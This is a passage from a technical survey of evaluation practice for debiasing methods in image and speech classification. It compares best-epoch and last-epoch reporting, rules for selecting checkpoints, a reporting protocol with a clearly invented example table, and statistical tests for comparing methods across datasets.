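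Their ERM runs show that either kind of variation can be larger. On Edge, the tail averages of the ten runs have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 2.3 points within a typical run. On Silhouette, the figures are 1.3 points between runs and 2.1 within them. The ten networks are the same in both cases, so which kind is larger depends on the test set as well as on the training. The standard deviations in the paper's summary of the last 30 epochs (3.7 points for Edge and 2.4 for Silhouette) combine both kinds. Differences between runs account for about 60% of the variance on Edge and about 25% on Silhouette.

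The gap measures change within a run, so it can be large even when a method's results are highly reproducible. Reweighting with true annotations loses 8.7 points after its peak on Colored MNIST, but the decline is predictable, as last-epoch accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over the three runs by Zhao and colleagues. On Biased CelebA the gap is slightly smaller, at 7.8 points, but the standard deviation of last-epoch accuracy is 5.1 points. That result is unstable in the everyday sense, since someone repeating the training could end up several points higher or lower. Standard deviations from three runs are rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

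Conversely, methods with similar gaps can differ in how reproducible their scores are. On the second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, ECS+GA and LfF have gaps of 1.6 and 1.7 points, but their last-epoch scores have standard deviations of 2.6 and 0.2. LfF is therefore much more reproducible on this dataset, although the two methods look equally stable when judged by the gap.

Results from language models suggest that variation within a run is often correlated with variation between runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more over the final checkpoints of a run also tended to have scores that varied more between runs. Variation over the final checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from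 initial weights, and 86% in noise from data order. A first estimate of how noisy a benchmark is could therefore come from one run.

But this finding is about ranking benchmarks for one type of model, and these benchmarks don't test for a misleading cue. It doesn't show that a debiasing method with a steady tail will give the same result when repeated. On Edge, ERM and InfoDrop both vary by about 2.2 points within a run's tail, but separate runs differ by 3.1 points for ERM and 4.1 for InfoDrop.

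Zhou and colleagues trained each language model ten times and scored the final checkpoints. Scores on standard validation sets hardly differed between runs, but on a test of numerical reasoning the highest and lowest scores were ten points apart. Accuracy on that test could also change sharply between adjacent checkpoints within a single run.

### Measures to report beside the gap

Three simple measures help to show what kind of curve produced a gap. The first is the standard deviation over the last n epochs,

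s = √( Σ (A_t − tail average)² / (n − 1) ),

where the sum runs over those n epochs. Heineman and colleagues divide this by the mean score so that they can compare benchmarks with different scales. For debiasing, it is easier to leave it in percentage points, like the gap.

The second measure is the share of epochs within two points of the peak,

share = (number of epochs with A_t ≥ best − 2) / T.

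This is the chance that stopping training at a random epoch would give accuracy within two points of the best. The two-point margin is arbitrary, so researchers should choose it before looking at the curves.

The third is the slope after the peak. It comes from fitting a straight line to the accuracies after the best epoch:

slope = Σ (t − mean t)(A_t − mean A) / Σ (t − mean t)².

The sums exclude the best epoch because it was chosen for its high accuracy and would tilt the line downwards. If the peak comes near the end of the run, too few epochs remain to estimate a meaningful slope.

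For the three made-up runs, the measures are roughly as follows.

| Run | Gap | Standard deviation over the last 20 epochs | Share within two points of the peak | Slope (points per 10 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 8 | 0 | 11% | −1.0 |
| Fluctuation | 7 | 1.7 | 9% | about 0 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 81% | about 0 |

The standard deviation and the slope distinguish the first two runs, but the share does not, because few epochs in either run come close to the peak. Those epochs are consecutive in the declining run, so a fixed stopping time could fall among them, but they are scattered in the fluctuating run, where no fixed stopping time would reliably land on one. The flat run scores well on all three measures, so they need to appear next to the accuracy itself.

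If accuracy is still falling during the tail, the standard deviation includes that decline as well as any fluctuation. A smooth decline of 0.2 points per epoch gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points over 20 epochs. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the spread of the differences between consecutive scores, which is zero for the smooth decline because every difference is −0.2. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a study of a Hindi language model, uses a related measure, the average size of the change between successive checkpoints. It would be 0.2 points for the smooth decline and about 1.9 for the fluctuating run.

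That study uses its measures to drop noisy benchmarks. Doing the same in debiasing would be a mistake, because wide swings in the score on an unbiased test set may be the only visible sign that the network keeps going back to relying on the misleading cue.

Among studies with a shift between training and test data, Kalischek and colleagues come closest to this kind of reporting, giving a tail average and standard deviation for every run. *Ensemble of Averages* (2021) plots accuracy on unseen domains throughout training and finds it unstable unless the weights are averaged over time, but plots are harder to compare between papers than numbers. The measure most similar to the share comes from ordinary ImageNet training, which has no such shift. *Improving Model Training by Periodic Sampling over Weight Distributions* (2019) counts how often accuracy improves from one epoch to the next or falls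 by no more than 0.2 points. It did so in 86% of epochs with standard training and 99% with a form of weight averaging. A margin of 0.2 points would be too strict for most debiasing benchmarks, where chance error alone can be larger.

### Methods designed to stop early

One objection to last-epoch scores is that they understate the performance of methods designed to stop early. Group DRO, for example, does much better on CelebA with early stopping than when it trains until the network fits every training image. Reporting only its accuracy after the longer training would misrepresent how well it works when used as intended.

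The objection holds for such methods, but it doesn't justify best-epoch scores. A stopping rule that uses no test labels is part of the method, and researchers should score the checkpoint it selects. If the method behind the declining run specified 25 epochs of training, its score would be 87%, and the decline by epoch 100 would matter only to users who trained for longer than specified.

However, the rule has to be set before anyone looks at the test curve. Choosing it afterwards is oracle selection, even if the paper presents the 25 epochs as an ordinary setting. The rule must also be one that a user could follow, because otherwise the method's best-epoch score depends on a choice that its users can't make. "Use early stopping" is not a complete instruction without an unbiased validation set to show when to stop.

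A selection rule that avoids the test labels can still lead to a poor choice of checkpoint. In a second experiment, Nakib and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, 98.43%, and it scored 88.85% on a separate test set. An average of the run's weights, taken at the end of training, ranked last on validation but scored 94.76% on the test set. The fair score for a method with that selection rule is 88.85%, even though the same run produced a much better model.

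## Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

People who train a debiasing method have to pick one checkpoint without seeing test labels. They know the class labels of their training images and can usually set aside some of those images for validation. Identifying which validation images are bias-conflicting takes extra work and requires already knowing what the misleading cue is. Selection rules differ in how much of this information they need.

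### Stopping at a fixed last epoch

The simplest rule is to fix the number of epochs in advance and keep the final checkpoint. It needs no validation set, so every labelled image can go into training. In *Echoes*, Hu and colleagues train all models for 100 epochs and report accuracy at the last epoch because they assume "no prior knowledge of the biases".

Reporting last-epoch accuracy fixes the epoch but not the hyperparameters. Hu and colleagues use a plot of average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA to justify the factor by which *Echoes* reduces sample weights. Computing those accuracies requires gender and age labels. A paper can therefore report last-epoch scores and still use bias labels elsewhere.

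Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, compared stopping at the last epoch with three other rules for choosing a checkpoint. They did this while reproducing a study of contextual bias, the tendency to recognise an object by its usual surroundings. They trained an ordinary 50-layer network for 100 epochs on COCO-Stuff, a set of photographs that each show several labelled objects. For three of the four rules, they held out a fifth of the training images as a validation set. The table gives mean average precision on the test set, which measures how well the network ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.

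| Rule | Chosen epoch | Objects without their usual context | Objects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 36 | 22.0 | 64.0 |
| Best validation score without context | 79 | 22.9 | 64.1 |
| Best combined validation score | 68 | 23.0 | 64.2 |
| Last epoch | 100 | 22.9 | 63.8 |
| Last epoch, trained on all images | 100 | 23.9 | 65.0 |

On objects without their usual context, the last epoch scored within 0.1 points of the checkpoint chosen by the best rule. Returning the held-out images to the training set added one point, more than any validation rule gained. But Kim, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only for ordinary training, whose scores hardly changed in the later epochs. We can infer little from this about a method like LfF, which loses 23.4 points after its peak on Biased CelebA.

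LfF may have used the last-epoch rule on CelebA. Li, Hoogs and Xu write in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* that Nam and colleagues reported the accuracy at epoch 50, the end of their CelebA schedule. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues, who cite LfF as an example of best-epoch reporting. Li, Hoogs and Xu add that other users had trouble reproducing the scores, and link to a discussion in LfF's code repository. Their remark about epoch 50 covers only CelebA, so the rule for LfF's other datasets is still unknown.

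### Averaging accuracies and averaging weights

The final checkpoint can score low by chance. The tail average, taken over the last n epochs, reduces the effect of chance. It uses test labels to score the model but not to choose a checkpoint, provided that the researcher fixes n beforehand.

A tail average is a good way to compare methods, but it does not select a model to deploy, because it describes a stretch of training rather than a single checkpoint.

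Averaging the weights does produce a model. Let w_t be the network's weights after epoch t and f(w) the test accuracy of a network with weights w. The two quantities are

tail average = (1/n) × Σ f(w_t)

accuracy of the averaged weights = f((1/n) × Σ w_t),

where both sums run over the last n epochs. They generally differ, because accuracy is not a linear function of the weights. Averaging the weights takes little extra computing, since the training program can update a running mean after each epoch and store only one additional copy of the network. A network with batch normalisation also needs a further pass over the training data to recompute its internal statistics.

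The averaged network can be much better than a selected checkpoint, as it was in Nakib and colleagues' experiment with faked faces. But neither that study nor *Ensemble of Averages* used a debiasing method such as LfF or DFA, whose accuracy often declines as well as fluctuates. Averaging smooths out fluctuations, but if every network from the end of training has gone back to relying on colour, their average probably will too.

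### Average validation accuracy

When the validation set has no bias labels, researchers usually choose the epoch with the highest average validation accuracy. Li, Hoogs and Xu use this rule on CelebA, arguing that a method for unknown bias should not rely on bias labels at any stage. The rule requires holding out images that could have been used for training, and on biased validation data it can favour an ordinarily trained model over a better debiased one.

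In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured the loss for seven training methods on CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 random hyperparameter combinations five times each. They chose the combination and epoch first by worst-group validation accuracy, then by average validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four datasets. The third column is the second minus the reported loss.

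| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

The seven methods in this study lose 16.5 points on average. Only class subsampling, which discards images until all classes are the same size, loses over 20 points, the figure that later work cites. These losses also include the effect of choosing different hyperparameters, so the loss from picking the wrong epoch alone could be smaller.

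The selection rule also changes which method looks best. Selecting checkpoints by worst-group accuracy puts Group DRO 1.7 points ahead of group subsampling, but selecting by average accuracy puts it 2.8 points behind. With the same switch, Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra copies of the samples that a first model got wrong, goes from slightly better than ordinary training to 3.5 points worse. Group subsampling loses the least accuracy. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' observation that subsampling stays stable in long training runs, since a poor stopping rule does less damage if accuracy barely changes after its peak.

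### Worst-class accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, recommend a rule that needs only class labels. It computes validation accuracy for each class after every epoch and selects the checkpoint whose lowest class accuracy is highest. This takes no more computation than selecting by average validation accuracy.

To test it, Yang and colleagues applied several stopping rules to the validation curves of many methods on six datasets. Compared with an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy, stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lost an average of 1.8 points of worst-group test accuracy. Stopping at the highest mean of the class accuracies lost 2.7, and stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 15.0. Because they compared stopping points within each training run, these figures isolate the choice of checkpoint better than those of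 Idrissi and colleagues.

The advantage is concentrated in datasets with classes of unequal size. The next table combines their losses with their own classification of the datasets.

| Dataset | Unequal classes? | Loss, overall accuracy | Loss, worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Yes | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Yes | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | Yes | 18.6 | 5.0 |
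| CivilComments (online comments) | Yes | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | No | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | No | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Choosing the checkpoint by worst-class accuracy recovers at least ten points in each of the four datasets with unequal classes, but only 4.2 and 0.4 points in the other two. CelebA illustrates why. Idrissi and colleagues count 162,770 faces in its training set, of which 24,267 are blond and 1,387 are blond men. If the validation set has a similar mix, blond men account for 0.9% of overall accuracy but 5.7% of accuracy on the blond class. A network that answers "not blond" too often also does badly on the blond class, whatever the person's gender.

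This mechanism disappears when the classes are equal in size and equally biased. If 99% of the validation images in every class are bias-aligned, those images also determine 99% of each class's accuracy, so worst-class accuracy is nearly as insensitive to bias-conflicting images as average accuracy is. Colored MNIST and Biased Waterbirds have classes of about equal size, so the small average loss of 1.8 points probably doesn't apply to them.

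Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints in a larger comparison, with no bias labels at any stage. LfF reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.0% on Waterbirds, against 69.1% for ordinary training, but 53.0% on CelebA, against 57.6%. LfF is also ahead on Waterbirds and behind on CelebA in Zhao and colleagues' last-epoch scores, which are for more biased versions of the two datasets. Over all twelve datasets in Yang and colleagues' comparison, LfF averaged 52.9% and ordinary training 59.9%.

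### Rules that use bias labels

If the validation images have bias labels, a researcher can choose the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. This criterion targets the group on which a biased model does worst, but ignores changes in the other groups. It is standard even for methods that don't need bias labels in training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, uses worst-group accuracy to choose the checkpoint for every method it compares, including those that don't use group labels.

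The Align-Conflict (AC) score, which Lee and colleagues propose in their 2022 study of evaluation, needs only to know whether each validation image is bias-aligned or bias-conflicting. If a is the accuracy on bias-aligned images and c the accuracy on bias-conflicting ones, the score is their harmonic mean,

AC = 2ac / (a + c).

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs when they are far apart. A checkpoint with accuracies of 100% and 20% has an ordinary mean of 60% but an AC score of 33%.

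Suppose a researcher has to choose between two checkpoints using a validation set in which 99% of the images are bias-aligned. Assume also that the classes are equal in size and that each checkpoint's accuracy is the same across classes.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned accuracy | 98 | 90 | |
| Bias-conflicting accuracy | 40 | 70 | |
| Average accuracy | 97.4 | 89.8 | A |
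| Worst-class accuracy | 97.4 | 89.8 | A |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40 | 70 | B |
| AC score | 56.8 | 78.8 | B |

Average accuracy for A is 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 40 = 97.4%, so its poor result on bias-conflicting images barely lowers it. The AC score is 2 × 98 × 40 / 138 = 56.8% for A and 2 × 90 × 70 / 160 = 78.8% for B.

With ten classes, the AC score is often more practical than worst-group accuracy. Colored MNIST has 90 combinations of a digit and a wrong colour, but a validation set of 1,000 images with 1% bias-conflicting samples has only ten images to cover them. The AC score pools those ten images, but a good pooled accuracy can hide a class on which the model does very badly.

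The AC score also weights errors differently from the test set. A checkpoint with 70% bias-aligned and 75% bias-conflicting accuracy has an AC score of 72.4%, well below B's. But on an unbiased test set with ten classes, where nine tenths of the images are bias-conflicting, its accuracy would be 74.5%, compared with 72.0% for B. Researchers who know the test set's composition could use its weights instead, but they would then be tuning to that particular mix.

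Another rule judges each checkpoint after refitting its last layer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *ProME* that a network may have learned useful features even if its last layer combines them badly. They therefore freeze each candidate network, fit a new last layer on validation data balanced across groups, and keep the combination with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. This rule can select a checkpoint that performed poorly with its original last layer.

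ProME reaches an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best other method with the same access to labels. It also trains the network differently, so the improvement cannot be credited to the selection rule alone. The rule relies heavily on the labelled images, using them to fit the last layer, tune it and rank the candidates.

All three rules require someone to know the cue and label it. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) warns that group labels can be prohibitively expensive and may miss subtle biases that a model has learned. Lee and colleagues' score reduces the expense because it needs labels only for a small validation set. It still requires the bias to be known, and they hope later work will remove the need for these labels altogether.

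### How much the Align-Conflict score helped

Lee and colleagues compared the AC score with average validation accuracy as ways to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints for nine methods, including vanilla training and LfF. Each cell below gives accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, averaged over the nine methods, first when average validation accuracy was used for selection and then when the AC score was used.

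| Bias-conflicting share of training data | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.3 / 35.2 | 51.1 / 51.3 | 33.3 / 52.1 |
| 1% | 39.5 / 51.1 | 58.3 / 59.8 | 36.1 / 54.8 |
| 2% | 58.6 / 63.3 | 66.1 / 68.3 | 34.4 / 54.9 |
| 5% | 79.4 / 79.6 | 76.2 / 79.1 | 42.8 / 61.1 |
| 20% | 90.4 / 90.5 | 90.7 / 91.2 | 65.1 / 69.9 |

On Waterbirds, the AC score adds 18 to 21 points at every level of bias except the mildest. On Colored MNIST, it adds about 11 points under severe bias and almost nothing once 5% of the samples are bias-conflicting. On BFFHQ, the gain never exceeds three points, and it is only 0.2 points when 0.5% of the samples are bias-conflicting.

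These results also show how LfF performs when the checkpoint is chosen without the test set. On Colored MNIST with 2% bias-conflicting samples, LfF scores 82.6% and vanilla training 66.8%, a lead of 15.8 points. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments at the same level of bias, LfF led by 13.1 points at the best epoch but only 1.6 at the last. At 5%, LfF leads by 4.9 points with the AC score, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' experiments it was behind vanilla training at the last epoch. The figures are not directly comparable, because the set-ups differ and Lee and colleagues also tuned hyperparameters, but they suggest that using a labelled validation set can recover much of the accuracy that LfF loses after its peak.

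LfF's results on Waterbirds are less favourable. Its accuracy on bias-conflicting images, which show birds in the unusual habitat, is higher than vanilla training's at all five levels of bias. But its accuracy on the whole unbiased test set is 2.6 to 7.4 points lower, because it loses more accuracy on birds in their usual habitat than it gains on the bias-conflicting images.

### When few validation samples are bias-conflicting

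Rules that use bias labels depend on the rarest images in the validation set. If 1% of 1,000 validation images are bias-conflicting, there are only ten such images, of which checkpoint A's 40% means four correct and checkpoint B's 70% means seven. If these were the checkpoints' true accuracies and their errors were independent, B would do no better than A on the ten images about 12% of the time. The AC score would then pick A, the worse model. Both checkpoints are tested on the same images, so their errors would be correlated and the mistake somewhat rarer. But the rule has to choose among 100 or more epochs, many of them closer in accuracy than A and B.

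Labelling 10,000 images instead would give 100 bias-conflicting ones and make this mistake very unlikely. But that is a lot of labelling, and BFFHQ's whole training set has fewer than 100 bias-conflicting images.

Noise of this kind may explain why the AC score helped so little on BFFHQ. In a side experiment with 1% bias-conflicting samples, Lee and colleagues report bias-conflicting validation accuracies of 57%, 58% and 74% for three versions of LfF's biased model, with standard deviations of 2.74, 2.74 and 4.18. Five trials with accuracies in multiples of five points would give such figures, which suggests that the validation set had 20 bias-conflicting images. An accuracy of 60% on 20 images has a standard error of 11 points. With 0.5% bias-conflicting samples, there would be about half as many of these images and even more noise. The larger gain at 5% fits this explanation, though BFFHQ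 checkpoints may also differ less from one another than Waterbirds checkpoints do.

Noise in a validation score can lead researchers to choose a worse model, but it doesn't inflate the published accuracy, which is measured on separate test images.

Worst-group accuracy becomes noisier as the number of groups grows. Suppose a model is truly 70% accurate on every group and the validation set has 20 images per group. The lowest observed accuracy would average about 60% with four groups and about 46% with 64, and chance alone would determine which group came last.

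In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) therefore propose selecting on the mean accuracy of the M worst groups. In their image datasets, each class mostly appears in one artistic style, so style is the misleading cue. With K classes and K styles, there are K² groups. They tuned group subsampling on a texture dataset using three selection rules and ran each configuration 50 times. With four or more classes, selecting on the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than selecting on the single worst.

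With eight classes, even choosing checkpoints by average validation accuracy worked slightly better than choosing them by worst-group accuracy. This result doesn't justify returning to average accuracy on a biased validation set, because Mussard and colleagues' validation sets are balanced across groups, which gives rare combinations their full weight in the average. Their rule also requires group labels, and its benefit depends on having many groups. With only four, the mean of the three worst is close to the mean of all of them.

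### Which mix of images to tune for

Any validation score assigns weights to the groups, and a user may not know which weights will suit the data the model meets later. Shrestha and colleagues tested how much this matters with a score whose weights they could vary,

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α × Acc_g / Σ p_g^α,

where p_g is group g's share of the training data, Acc_g is the accuracy on that group, and the sums run over all groups. At α = 1 the groups have the same weights as in the training data, and at α = 0 they all count equally. Negative values favour rare groups, while values above 1 exaggerate the training bias. With Idrissi and colleagues' counts for CelebA, the weight on blond men changes as follows.

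| α | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on blond men | 91% | 25% | 5% | 0.9% | 0.02% |

Shrestha and colleagues trained nine models per method, with different learning rates and weight decays (the strength of the L2 penalty), and chose among them using seven values of α from −1 to 2. They varied hyperparameters, not epochs, but choosing when to stop training requires the same choice of weights. On CelebA, test accuracy on blond men depended strongly on α for group DRO and group reweighting. LfF was sensitive to α on both blond men and the other groups. The two methods least sensitive to α, one of them IRM, did no better than ordinary training. On a digit dataset with seven misleading cues, the same learning rate and weight decay were best for every method, so the choice of α probably mattered less there.

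They also found that LfF's usual constant, q = 0.7, gave 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on the other groups. The best unbiased accuracy came from q = 0.1, which amplifies the bias much less. A user without bias labels would have had no reason to change the setting.

In the example with checkpoints A and B, B has the higher weighted accuracy only if bias-conflicting images carry more than 21% of the weight. A user who expects nearly all future images to resemble the training data would get more correct answers from A. Choosing B makes sense only if the user expects the cue to fail more often in use than in the training data, or judges that an error on the rare group matters more than an error on other images.

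## Comparing methods and checking a published results table

Even with a good selection rule, a comparison is unfair if one method gets more tuning than another, or if the researchers choose the rule after seeing the results. They can prevent both problems by settling everything that could favour one method before anyone looks at a test score.

### A reporting protocol

1. Fix the training length, the learning-rate schedule and the selection rule, and write them down. If a method comes with its own stopping rule, score it under that rule as well as under the common one.
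2. Give every method, including ERM, the same tuning budget. That means the same number of hyperparameter settings, judged on the same validation data. Runs of auxiliary models count towards the budget.
3. Retrain each method at its chosen setting with several new seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). The run that won the tuning may have won by luck.
4. Score every epoch of these runs on the test set, but don't look at the scores until all runs are over.
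5. Report the score of the selected checkpoint as the headline. Beside it, give the last-epoch score, the best-epoch score marked as an oracle result, the best-last gap, and the spread over seeds.
6. Publish the accuracy of every epoch of every run. Five runs of 100 epochs give only 500 numbers per method, and with them a reader can apply a different rule without retraining anything.

Researchers most often neglect the second step, because tuning a rival method is tedious and brings them no credit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, compared their method with group DRO on two collections of emotional speech. They disclose that they did not tune group DRO and note that tuning might help. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 53.3%, slightly below ERM's 54.0%, even though it used bias labels and ERM did not. A single setting can matter a lot, as *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection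 Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) shows. They tried five values of one hyperparameter of their own method on MetaShift, the dataset of cats and dogs, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 67.0% to 82.2%.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the scores vary. If two methods' scores both have standard deviation s, each method needs about 16s²/d² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points. Kalischek and colleagues call selection by validation accuracy their most rigorous rule, but warn that it also gives the most variable scores. For ERM on Silhouette, the standard deviation over ten runs is 2.4 points under this rule. If both methods varied that much, detecting a two-point difference would take about 23 runs of each. Three runs, the usual number in debiasing papers, are enough only when the scores vary little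 or the difference is large.

### A model table

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose ERM and two debiasing methods are each run for 100 epochs, with 20 hyperparameter settings per method and five new seeds for the final runs. The selection rule is the highest AC score on a validation set with bias labels. Each cell gives the mean and standard deviation over the five final runs.

| Method | Selected checkpoint (headline) | Last epoch | Best epoch (oracle) | Best-last gap |
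|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.4 ± 0.7 | 70.1 ± 0.8 | 71.5 ± 0.6 | 1.4 ± 0.5 |
| Method A | 78.3 ± 0.7 | 77.8 ± 0.9 | 79.6 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 0.6 |
| Method B | 78.5 ± 2.6 | 71.6 ± 3.1 | 84.2 ± 1.4 | 12.6 ± 3.0 |

A reader can work out from the table how certain each difference is. If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over k runs each, a 95% interval for the difference between their means is

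difference ± t × √((s₁² + s₂²) / k).

With five runs per method, the multiplier t is about 2.3 if the two spreads are equal and rises towards 2.8 if one method varies much more than the other. Welch's t-test gives the exact value.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A minus ERM, selected checkpoint | 7.9 | 6.9 to 8.9 |
| B minus ERM, selected checkpoint | 8.1 | 4.9 to 11.3 |
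| B minus A, selected checkpoint | 0.2 | −3.0 to 3.4 |
| A minus B, last epoch | 6.2 | 2.4 to 10.0 |
| B minus ERM, last epoch | 1.5 | −2.3 to 5.3 |

For a user who has a validation set with bias labels, both methods clearly beat ERM, but the table doesn't show which is better, since B could be three points better than A or three points worse. A user without such labels has to keep the last checkpoint and should prefer A, and may gain nothing from B over ERM.

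B's best-epoch score of 84.2% suggests that B could be the stronger method with a better selection rule, but it doesn't establish that B is stronger now. A paper that reported only best-epoch scores would have shown B 4.6 points ahead.

The intervals cover the variation between runs but not the error from a finite test set. All the runs share the same test images, so adding seeds doesn't reduce that error. When a score depends on a few dozen images, as worst-group accuracy often does, the test-set error can be larger than the variation between runs.

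### Testing differences across several datasets

Averaging accuracy over datasets gives the most weight to the datasets where methods differ most. The Friedman test avoids this by ranking the methods within each dataset. For n methods and m datasets, let R_i be the average rank of method i, with 1 as the best. The test computes

χ² = 12m / (n(n + 1)) × (Σ R_i² − n(n + 1)² / 4)

F = (m − 1)χ² / (m(n − 1) − χ²).

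If all the methods were equally good, their average ranks would be close to (n + 1)/2 and F would be around 1. A large F means at least some methods differ. A follow-up such as the Nemenyi test then compares the methods in pairs, using a threshold adjusted for the number of pairs.

Kalischek and colleagues applied both tests to eight methods on ten datasets, using the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy in each run. Besides the methods already described, they included Stylized ERM, which is ordinary training on images repainted with other textures, and Debiased, which trains on images with conflicting shape and texture and gives credit for both labels. They also included two versions of DeepAugment, named CAE and EDSR after the networks that distort their training images.

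The Friedman test gave F = 7.46 (p = 0.000002) on all ten datasets. A stricter version, which excluded the three datasets made by the same technique as some method's training images, gave F = 4.98 (p = 0.00045). The methods therefore differ in both cases. The next table gives each method's average rank, calculated from the published accuracies, and the Nemenyi p-value for each method against ERM.

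| Method | Average rank, all datasets | Average rank, stricter set | p against ERM, all | p against ERM, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.5 | 5.4 | | |
| pAdaIN | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 0.897 |
| SagNet | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| InfoDrop | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stylized ERM | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Debiased | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.211 | 0.505 |
| DeepAugment (CAE) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.053 | 0.241 |
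| DeepAugment (EDSR) | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.478 | 0.897 |

No method beats ERM at the 5% level on either set of datasets, though DeepAugment (CAE) comes very close across all ten. The only significant differences are between debiasing methods. Across all ten datasets, Debiased and DeepAugment (CAE) beat both pAdaIN and SagNet, but on the stricter set they beat only pAdaIN.

Kalischek and colleagues describe the stricter set as data with a true shift from the training images. The published F value fits seven datasets, however, and one of those is ordinary ImageNet, which has no shift. Without it, F rises to about 8.1, but DeepAugment (CAE) still falls short of a significant lead over ERM. Its average rank is 3.75 places better, and the Nemenyi test requires 4.29. (The required difference at the 5% level is 3.03 × √(n(n + 1) / (6m)) for eight methods. The paper prints this formula with n and m swapped,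 but its p-values fit the standard form.)

### Why a failed test does not prove equality

The Nemenyi test can miss real differences when there are few datasets. For example, if one of eight methods ranks exactly one place above ERM on every dataset, that lead would be significant only with at least 111 datasets.

Debiased scored higher than ERM on all ten datasets, by 0.6 points on ordinary ImageNet and by up to 8.2 on Edge, yet its Nemenyi p-value is 0.211. If two methods were equally good and the datasets independent, the chance that one of them would win all ten is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 0.002. Multiplying by seven, for the seven methods compared with ERM, gives 0.014. On the stricter set, the result is 0.11. This simpler test isn't conclusive, because choosing a test after seeing the scores is much like choosing an epoch that way, and because some of the datasets closely resemble each other.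 But it makes the Nemenyi result hard to treat as evidence that Debiased is no better than ERM.

Average ranks can also hide large differences in opposite directions. On Edge, Stylized ERM reaches 58.4% and ERM reaches 22.6%, and the runs of each method vary by only about three points. On ordinary ImageNet, Stylized ERM reaches 55.9% and ERM reaches 73.8%. The p-value of 0.9 means that neither method ranks consistently higher, although their accuracies are very different. Kalischek and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant result as proof that two methods are equal, and add that there may be too few observations to detect a difference.

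To claim that two methods are equally good, a researcher must first choose a margin too small to matter in practice, say one point, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. In the model table, the interval for B minus A extends about three points on each side of the estimate. Even if the two methods had identical mean scores, fitting the interval within a one-point margin would take around 30 runs of each.

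### What papers from 2025 and 2026 state

Four recent papers differ in how they report checkpoint choice, but they are too small a sample to show how common each practice is.

*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks training images by how strongly they show misleading cues, then uses the ranking to train a less biased network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose NSF in *Let Samples Speak*. NSF corrects a network's features after ordinary training. Their 2026 paper on the speech data extends NSF to CHORD, which uses several other pretrained networks to help find the bias-conflicting samples. D2CP, by Zhao, He and colleagues, infers the misleading cue with an image-generating model and trains separate branches for the label and the cue.

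| Method and date | Stated rule | Data used | Source of rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebra, January 2025 | Hyperparameters tuned on a validation set | A small "supervised" set, which seems to mean one with bias labels | Copied from an earlier benchmark paper for UrbanCars |
| NSF, December 2025 | Last epoch | Validation images without bias labels, for fitting the correction | Not stated |
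| D2CP, June 2026 | Highest worst-group validation accuracy | Validation groups, with no indication of whether they are true or inferred | Original papers where available, own runs otherwise |
| CHORD, November 2026 | Last epoch | Validation images without bias labels, for fitting the correction and the classifier | The better of the published score and the team's own rerun |

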